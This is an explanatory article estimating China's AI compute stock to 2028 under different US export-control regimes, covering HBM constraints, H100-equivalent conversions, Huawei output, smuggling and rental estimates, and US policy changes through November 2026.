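# Projections of China's AI compute stock under alternative US export-control regimes

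## What is being projected, and which export controls could change it?

Projections of China's AI compute stock are estimates of how much AI processing power Chinese companies and state bodies will own in future, and most run to between 2027 and 2030. The results depend heavily on US export controls, which limit the AI chips, chip parts and chipmaking machines that companies may sell to China. Analysts therefore usually give a separate figure for each set of rules they think plausible. Many of the numbers come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

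The number of AI chips matters because a developer needs tens of thousands of them working together to train a leading AI model, and additional chips to answer users' queries once it is trained.

### What an AI chip is made of

An AI chip is a package of several components. The logic die, a single piece of silicon, does the arithmetic, and manufacturers cannot make one much larger than about 850 square millimetres. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and consists of stacked memory dies that hold the model's numbers and feed them to the logic die at high speed. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Joining these parts into one device is called packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI's study of the chip roadmap of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

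Nobody can sell half a chip, so the scarcest component sets the output. Suppose a company has D good logic dies, M good memory stacks and the capacity to package P chips, and each chip takes d dies and m stacks. Then

finished chips = y × min(D/d, M/m, P)

where y is the share of packages that work. Take Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, which carries 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had hoarded about 13 million such stacks from foreign makers by the end of 2024. Thirteen million divided by eight gives 1.6 million chips, and at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, 1.3 million. A warehouse full of spare logic dies would not add one chip to that. Nor can Huawei freely swap one kind of memory for another: its newer Ascend 950DT takes 24-gigabyte stacks of a faster type, so the hoard is no use for it.

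Yield, the share of manufactured parts that work, falls steeply as dies get bigger. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone processor, would yield about 12% at 800. Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

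Washington can restrict China's access to finished chips, HBM, or the lithography machines that print fine circuits. Epoch AI judges that the limits on lithography will keep SMIC, China's leading maker of logic dies, at roughly the 5-to-7-nanometre class of manufacturing until at least the end of the decade. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Memory is the tighter constraint in 2026, because CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in volume.

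### Stock, additions and rented chips

Each year's stock is the previous year's stock plus new additions, minus the chips that owners retire. A country's share of the additions can differ a great deal from its share of the stock. Suppose a country owns 10% of the world's AI compute and acquires 4% of the new chips in a year when the world total doubles. Its stock grows by 40%, but its share falls from 10% to 7%. Growth that fast is plausible. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of deliveries by the largest chip designers, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever. Epoch AI therefore makes no explicit allowance for retirements, which it expects to have only a small effect.

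The database counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, though some may wait months for a data centre. This delay can matter for China in particular. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators had withheld approval for large imports. If counted as delivered, these chips would add more to China's stock than everything Huawei made in 2025, even though none of them are working yet. The 600,000 figure needs some caution, because Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales of this chip generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 a chip if all 600,000 were sold in that quarter, far below any plausible price.

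Chinese companies can also use compute they don't own by renting time on someone else's cluster over the internet, which doesn't require importing any chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that such access has become powerful enough to support frontier development. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. A supercomputer's location doesn't show who uses it either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in China and 75% in the United States, but warned that many of these machines are open to remote users elsewhere.

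China's stock is defined by ownership, so it includes a chip that the Chinese company Alibaba owns in a Malaysian data centre but not one that it rents there from a foreign firm. The excluded capacity is large. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress estimated that overseas rental would supply about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of the year, or roughly one unit rented for every three owned, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

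### Counting in H100s

Chips differ so much in performance that counting them is a poor measure of total compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on the H100 chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplying by the number of chips.

The H200 counts as one H100e because it uses the same logic die as the H100. It has more memory, with six HBM stacks of a more advanced type instead of five, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H20, a weakened version that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits, has about a sixth of the H200's processing power.

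Converting Blackwell chips to H100e is less straightforward because they support a shorter number format. Chips can work with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second but cause more calculation errors. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, go no lower than 8 bits (FP8), whereas Blackwell chips go down to 4 (FP4). The B300, the flagship Blackwell, performs 13,500 trillion operations per second at FP4 and 4,500 trillion at FP8. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion at FP8, so the B300 is worth about 2.3 H100e by that measure.

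US regulators use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The B300 scores 13,500 × 4, or 54,000, which makes it worth 3.4 H100s. If the B300 is rated at 15,000 trillion operations per second instead, it is worth 2.5 H100s by the 8-bit count and 3.8 by TPP. The 3.8 figure is the usual factor for converting B300-equivalents into H100e. On either rating, a fleet of B300s counts as 50% larger under TPP than under the 8-bit count. The same 100,000 B300-equivalents could be counted as 230,000 or 380,000 H100e, depending on the measure and the rating.

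Which of the two is fairer depends on whether developers compute in 4 bits. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress thought that most training did not yet use 4 bits, and it preferred FP8 for most comparisons. Assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, it estimated the US advantage in AI compute produced in 2026 at 21 times if Blackwells run at FP8 and 49 times if they run at FP4. That spread is wider than TPP would give, because the think tank counted the threefold gain in operations in full. Epoch AI's study of Huawei refers to TPP in its main text, but a footnote shows that the calculation used 8-bit speed.

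Another measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its logic die. Training is limited mostly by arithmetic speed. When running a finished model, the chip has to reread the model's stored numbers to produce each new piece of an answer, so the logic die is often idle until data arrives. For that work, a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can be more useful than its H100e value indicates. The table compares the three measures, calculated from specifications that Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress give.

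| Chip | H100e by 8-bit speed | H100e by TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The 910C has more arithmetic performance than the 950DT but less bandwidth. The two versions of the 950 share a logic die and so have the same H100e value, though one has two and a half times the bandwidth of the other. The 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's performance by TPP, between a fifth and a quarter by 8-bit speed, and half by bandwidth. Chinese output therefore looks better when assessed for serving users than for training.

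All of these figures are theoretical. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to lag Nvidia's by more in practice than their H100e values imply, because Huawei's software is much less mature.

### US policy from 2022 to December 2026

US policy has changed direction more than once, and it moved again in November 2026. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: the Biden administration began to require licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China, which cut the country off from some of the most powerful ones, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).
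- December 2024: Washington extended the controls to HBM. Chinese buyers saw it coming, and the 13 million stacks mentioned above date largely from the last months before the rules took effect.
- April 2025: the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, and about three months later it reversed itself, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts. The April controls also caught the MI308, a chip that Nvidia's competitor AMD had designed for the Chinese market, and AMD took an $800 million charge, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, note.
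- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States. A month earlier his administration had decided against exports of the B30A, a proposed cut-down Blackwell.
- 13 January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, put the H200 decision into a formal rule. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to limits on quantity and use.
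- 16 November 2026: BIS released a rule on rented compute. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives companies with headquarters in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of about 760 H100s.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

The rule of 16 November closed a gap that had existed since the controls began. They covered shipments to China and to companies headquartered there, but those companies could still rent the same chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final" rule, which means BIS enforces it while collecting comments. Comments are due by 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced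 Chips* (2026), so the terms could still change.

Nvidia chose to halt the sales, which the government still permits. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the preceding quarter, about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for the exports, had resigned the week before the halt over an affair with an executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an allegation that Beijing denies. The board reinstated him on 23 November, but Nvidia has not so far loosened its policy. On 30 November it said it would apply the new data-centre rule worldwide and require specialist cloud firms outside the United States to use software that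 verifies where their chips are, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the BIS rule within a day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried in full its spokesperson's threat that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. Two days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The meeting was friendly but left the chip dispute unresolved, to judge by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments' trade truce runs to 10 January 2027, and the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Restricting mineral exports is an obvious way for Beijing to apply pressure. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium,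 germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse in late November, though one economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought that new controls on rare earths would wreck the truce. Press coverage up to 3 December does not appear to record any countermeasure being taken.

### The regimes compared

These shifts make "current policy" a slippery baseline. An analyst who used the phrase in early December 2025 meant a world without legal H200 sales. By February 2026 it meant a world with them, and by the end of November a world in which Washington allows the sales and Nvidia declines to make them. The date of a projection therefore matters almost as much as its label. With that caution, the scenarios fall into five groups:

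- Present controls, as they stood in early December 2026. Washington bars Blackwell chips and their successors, the Rubin generation, from China, and restricts HBM and advanced lithography machines. H200s are legal under licence but Nvidia is not shipping them, and large-scale rental abroad falls under the November rule.
- Stricter controls, which could mean tighter limits on chipmaking tools and components, or a more complete end to rented compute.
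- Renewed sales, in which Nvidia resumes shipments of the H20 or H200, or Washington goes further and approves a Blackwell such as the B30A.
- Domestic breakthroughs, above all in HBM output and in yield. Washington does not choose these, but they decide how much its restrictions on foreign chips and parts still bite.
- More smuggling of finished chips or of HBM, in which the law stays as it is and enforcement fails.

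## How much AI compute does China have now, and how are projections built from it?

Chinese companies and state bodies owned roughly 1.8 million H100e of AI chips at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9% of the world total. Without smuggled chips, the figure is about 1.1 million, or just over 5%. Chinese firms were renting perhaps another million from foreign owners. All of these numbers are uncertain, and some published totals seem to contradict each other only because they cover different things.

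### What Chinese owners have bought and built

The 5% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which announced a database that assigns the world's leading AI chips to their owners as of the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* defines "China" in the database as all mainland customers who bought through official channels.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's legal sales to China mostly from the company's revenue, including revenue from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. The median estimate is about 400,000 H100e since 2022. AMD disclosed $390 million of Chinese sales of its MI308X chip in 2025, which at $12,000 each comes to 32,500 chips, or a little over 20,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese owners hold every Ascend chip and that Huawei sold all it made, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that the second assumption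 may be wrong.

Huawei is the biggest component, and the outside analysts Epoch AI relies on for production volumes disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Epoch AI uses about 800,000 and suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China. It converts this to 530,000 H100e (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000), on top of 180,000 for 2024. If the department's number were right for all Ascends, China's stock would be about 400,000 H100e smaller.

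The world total is about 20 million H100e. Google owns about 5 million, more than four times what Chinese buyers had acquired legally or made themselves. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The world total is uncertain. Nine days after publishing the database, Epoch AI cut the total by about 1 million H100e because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "other owners" category (*Changelog*, 2026). That correction raises China's share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

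The April figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. Aqib Zakaria tried to include all of these in the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-article series that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. His count is also for roughly the end of 2025, although his figures for several small chipmakers stop in mid-2025.

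Zakaria found about 460,000 H100e of legal imports. Nearly half of this comes from 1.5 million H20s, each worth about 0.15 H100e. He notes that this unit understates the H20's usefulness, because its high memory bandwidth may make it better than an H100 at serving users. His count of domestic chips includes Huawei and nine smaller firms. The largest of the nine is Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with an estimated 470,000 chips, but these are weak and amount to about 70,000 H100e.

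The table shows the two counts side by side. Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate separately, in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The totals in the Epoch AI column are simple sums of its medians.

| H100e at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk, supply side |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 420,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 700,000 |
| Other Chinese chipmakers | not counted | 200,000 |
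| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| **Owned stock** | **1.8 million** | **1.8 million** |
| Rented from foreign owners | not counted | 1,026,000 |
| **Owned and rented** | | **2.8 million** |

The agreement on 1.8 million is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria took his figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei largely from Epoch AI, so those rows would be expected to match closely. In the other two rows, he has about 200,000 fewer H100e from smuggling and about 200,000 more from small chipmakers, and these differences happen to cancel. According to the *Methodology* for its sales database, Epoch AI has since added one of those chipmakers, Cambricon, using a revenue-based model.

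Zakaria acknowledges that the rented million is the least certain part of his total, and gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He assigned a plausible size to each overseas cluster he knew of, the largest of which Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier for unreported clusters. ChinaTalk describes the resulting 2.8 million as more than an eighth of the world's compute. That is a fair description of what Chinese developers can use, though they rent over a third of it.

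### Working backwards from demand

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also estimates 2.8 million H100e, using a very different method. In it, Nick Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and estimated how many chips that work would take. He and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino estimates that answering users' queries, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and similar tasks use the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. The largest item is business customers' use of AI models, at 50,000, which he gets by assuming that Chinese firms use about 40% as much as American ones. The roughly 300 million people who use chatbots only occasionally account for 1,000. He is least confident in the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, about which little information is public.

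Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, for instance at night. Corvino assumes they are in use 55% of the time, so 237,000 chips in use imply about 431,000 installed.

For training, he instead adds up the chip-hours used in a year. He starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, and raises that figure by half because he thinks Chinese labs understate their compute. He then allows for several runs a year at each of the big companies, for smaller labs and for failed experiments, which brings the total to 298 million H100e-hours. If a training cluster runs four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so 298 million hours requires about 128,000 chips.

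Together these make a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are operating at any moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, held in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a total of about 2.8 million H100e bought.

The result depends heavily on that last step. It would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, and the 20% figure is based on conversations and on ranges that others have proposed. The calculation also seems to adjust for idle chips twice. If 20% of the fleet is operating at a given moment, only the chips in operation should be divided by 20%. These are 237,000 for serving users plus about 34,000 for training on an average day, which gives a fleet of about 1.4 million. The match with Zakaria's total is therefore little evidence that either is right. A count of workloads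 also can't separate owned chips from rented ones, so even a reliable version would not yield the owned stock.

A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk articles cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, according to which the country's AI compute reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). The comment does not give the number format. The figure equals about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations. Both are well below 2.8 million, though an official count would presumably omit chips rented abroad and might omit smuggled ones. In *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, ChinaTalk later gave its own estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 million.

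The most reasonable starting point for projections of owned compute is 1.8 million H100e, though the evidence is compatible with anything from about 1.3 million to well over 2 million.

### From one year's stock to the next

To project the stock, analysts split each year's additions by source:

stock next year = stock this year − retired chips + legal imports + domestic output + smuggled chips

Errors in the starting stock affect projections less than errors in forecasting additions, because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's sales are about one and a half times those of all previous years combined. An error of a few hundred thousand H100e in the stock for 2025 therefore soon becomes small relative to the additions.

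Retirements matter even less, at least for the next few years. Scrapping all the A100s and A800s, the oldest Nvidia chips in Zakaria's count, would remove about 100,000 H100e, less than 6% of the owned stock. Neither Zakaria nor Epoch AI deducts burnt-out chips. Smuggled chips may fail sooner, since Nvidia would not service clusters built from them, but nobody has published a failure rate.

The additions take more care because some chips fit two categories. Huawei has relied on foreign parts, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count a Huawei chip with a logic die made in Taiwan as domestic output or as evasion of the controls. Either choice works if the forecaster counts the chip only once.

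### How memory sets domestic output

A forecast published on The Substrate in early 2026 illustrates the calculation for a single year. It models Huawei's output using the Ascend 910C, which needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and assumes a 70% packaging yield.

The model has about 9.4 million logic dies available. On their own they would be enough for 4.7 million packages, of which 3.3 million would work. HBM keeps actual output far below that:

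| HBM stacks available | Working 910Cs | Share of the 9.4 million dies used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 175,000 | 5% |
| 7 million | about 600,000 | 19% |
| 37.6 million | 3.3 million | 100% |

The last row shows how much memory Huawei would need to use all its dies, and no forecaster expects it to have nearly that much in 2026. Another million HBM stacks would yield 87,500 more chips, or about 70,000 H100e. Raising the packaging yield from 70% to 80% would increase output by a seventh with the same parts, because fewer memory stacks would end up in broken packages.

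Production of 9.4 million dies a year seems plausible. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them worked, 9.4 million good dies would take roughly 235,000 wafers a year, or 20,000 a month. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. It too thought that Chinese factories could make far more Ascend dies than the available memory could support. The die estimate could be wrong by half without changing the result.

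The memory estimate has no such margin. The upper figure of 7 million stacks is close to what would remain of the 13-million-stack hoard if Huawei's roughly 600,000 910Cs from 2025 used about 6 million. The lower figure would make sense if Huawei had used most of the hoard and new supply was still scarce. Output is more than three times as high under the upper figure as under the lower one.

A calculation like this also applies only to the chip it was built for. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses ordinary memory instead of HBM, so a model based on the 910C doesn't count it. That is one reason Epoch AI's later model puts Huawei's 2026 output much higher, at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. Other Chinese firms are also expanding. Cambricon was aiming for about 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips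 in 2026*. Some of those chips would reduce Huawei's output, however, because both companies depend on SMIC's factories and on scarce HBM.

### The Substrate's four pathways

The Substrate projected that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. For scale, the data centre that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to hold over 300,000. The projection excludes rented chips.

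It divides the acquisitions into four pathways. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 make up about 60%, and Ascend chips made in China about 25%. The remaining 15% or so consists of smuggled chips and Ascend chips made illegally for Huawei outside China through proxy companies. The table shows the total split by these shares and converted into H100e at two alternative rates, 2.3 per B300 (based on 8-bit speed) and 3.8 per B300 (based on total processing performance).

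| Pathway | Share | B300-equivalents | H100e at 2.3 | H100e at 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 60% | 190,000 | 440,000 | 730,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 25% | 80,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 15% | 50,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 100% | 320,000 | 740,000 | 1.2 million |

An H200 counts as one H100e under either measure, so the first row implies between 440,000 and 730,000 H200s, depending on which measure the B300 unit is based on. The second row implies between 230,000 and 380,000 910Cs, and both ends of that range fall between the two memory scenarios above.

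### Why the medians do not add up

The forecast is a Monte Carlo model, as are most of the estimates in this field. For each uncertain quantity, such as the number of HBM stacks or of licensed H200s, the forecaster chooses a range of values and how likely each is. A computer then picks a value for every quantity at random, works out the total and repeats this many thousands of times. (Zakaria's smuggling model used 200,000 draws.) The median is the total that half of the draws exceed, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

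Adding up the medians of the separate pathways generally gives a different number from the median of the total, usually a lower one. Suppose there are two pathways, and each is equally likely to bring in 50,000, 100,000 or 300,000 chips, independently of the other. Each has a median of 100,000, so the medians add up to 200,000. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 100,000, 150,000 (twice), 200,000, 350,000 (twice), 400,000 (twice) and 600,000, so the median total is 350,000.

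This happens because the distributions are lopsided. Neither smuggling nor licensed sales can fall below zero, but either could be several times its typical estimate. With several pathways, there is a good chance that at least one is high and pulls up the total. The Substrate's interval is also lopsided, reaching 170,000 below the median and 280,000 above it. Averages, unlike medians, add up. In the example, each pathway averages 150,000 and the total averages 300,000. The B300-equivalents in the table are therefore shares of the total, not medians for each pathway.

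The ends of the intervals cannot simply be added either, which is the mistake in Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk. His 90% range for China's owned and rented compute, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, almost exactly matches the sums of the low ends and the high ends of his four categories. A total as low as 1.8 million would normally require all four categories to fall near the bottom of their ranges at once, which is far less likely than one in twenty if the errors are unrelated. A rough correction on that assumption gives about 2.2 to 4 million.

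Assuming that errors are unrelated is convenient but sometimes a poor choice. Zakaria himself thinks that smuggling grew in 2025 partly because Washington had banned the H20, which left Chinese buyers short of legal chips. If legal sales and smuggling tend to move in opposite directions, a model that draws them independently will produce too many years in which both are high or both are low, and its interval will be too wide. Ignoring a shared error, by contrast, such as a wrong conversion factor for Huawei's chips, makes the interval too narrow.

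The Substrate's forecast depends most on H200 sales. Without them, the same shares leave about 130,000 B300-equivalents, or 290,000 to 490,000 H100e. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful H200 shipments into China as highly uncertain. If the whole forecast had come true, China would own about 2.5 to 3 million H100e at the end of 2026, before subtracting retired chips. With no H200s and everything else as predicted, it would own 2.1 to 2.3 million, or more if Epoch AI's higher figure for Huawei is right.

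## How much can China make under present controls through 2028?

Without American chips, China has to get nearly all its new AI compute from Huawei and a group of smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. That would be a record, but it is a poor guide to later years. Fewer than one in six of those chips has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China, and more than 40% of the computing power depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that is nearly gone.

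### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI starts from the memory that Huawei can get and works out how many chips of each type it would fill.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
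| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI rates the 910C at 0.8 H100e based on its 16-bit speed, because the chip has no native 8-bit floating-point format. TrendForce (2025) gives about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the 910C, against 989 trillion for the H100. In use the 910C seems to do worse. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations study, McGuire (2025) cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the chip delivers about 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, the 910Cs in the table would be worth about 260,000 H100e.

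Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with total computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

The largest number in the table, 750,000 950PRs, is also the least certain, because it comes from a press report of how many Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure is also Huawei's expectation, so the match adds only a little confidence.

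It is also unclear what memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI infers that it can't be true HBM, because the chip's bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies. Huawei markets it as HBM of its own design, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) describes it the same way. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 chips need about four times as much memory as the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can supply. If the 950PR's memory came from the same scarce production lines, Huawei could hardly make that many.

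Most of what Huawei makes will stay in China. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that domestic demand exceeded supply and that the company had no plans for large-scale exports, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

### The stockpiles behind the Ascend

Samsung supplied most of the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms had acquired by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung delivered 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the US controls and when they took effect.

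Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million memory stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used it to make roughly 300,000 of its older 910B chips, which take four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, which take eight. Those working chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, and including broken packages brings the total used to 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, assuming that Huawei used smuggled memory for some of its 2025 production and so saved part of the stockpile for 2026.

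The smuggling estimate is weak, as Epoch AI itself stresses. Epoch inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. By September 2025 the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis, which had exposed the suspected trade, believed this channel had closed, though it thought others might exist. If smuggled HBM contributed nothing in either year, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 720,000 H100e.

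Huawei also had a stockpile of logic dies. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought around $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, which would have required at least 2 million dies, or about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC could therefore have supplied almost all of these dies, and it is unclear how many Ascends SMIC had made by then.

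McGuire thinks SMIC may be able to make very few logic dies. The 950 has less computing power than its predecessor, the 910C, which he says could mean that SMIC is struggling to make large dies. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have ample capacity by the time the TSMC dies ran out, around the middle of 2026. Most projections follow SemiAnalysis and treat memory as the only limit. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures for domestic output become upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short before memory does.

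SMIC also produces chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes around eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for comparable chips at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reported. Extra wafers started in December 2026 would become chips in about August 2027.

### What Chinese memory alone can support

Once the foreign stacks are gone, the output of HBM-based Ascends depends on CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers take more. It also assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.

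CXMT's rate of 30,000 wafers a month in December is higher than its average for the year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises steadily, the average over those twelve months is at most about 9,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI says that adjusting for the rise in production and the five-month delay cuts its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

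By this estimate, Huawei would use Chinese HBM to make about 120,000 H100e in 2026, or half a percent of Nvidia's output, and just under 1 million in 2028, or about 1%. That is roughly eightfold growth in two years, while Nvidia's output would grow about fourfold, to nearly 100 million H100e. The uncertainty is wide for both companies, but Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese HBM would roughly match its 2026 output from all sources of memory.

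Huawei's gap with Nvidia is a third as large in memory bandwidth as in arithmetic, though it is still more than 30-fold. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would have the bandwidth of 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's. Much of the difference between the two gaps comes from Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960. It should have roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100, but its planned bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second exceeds the B300's 8, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

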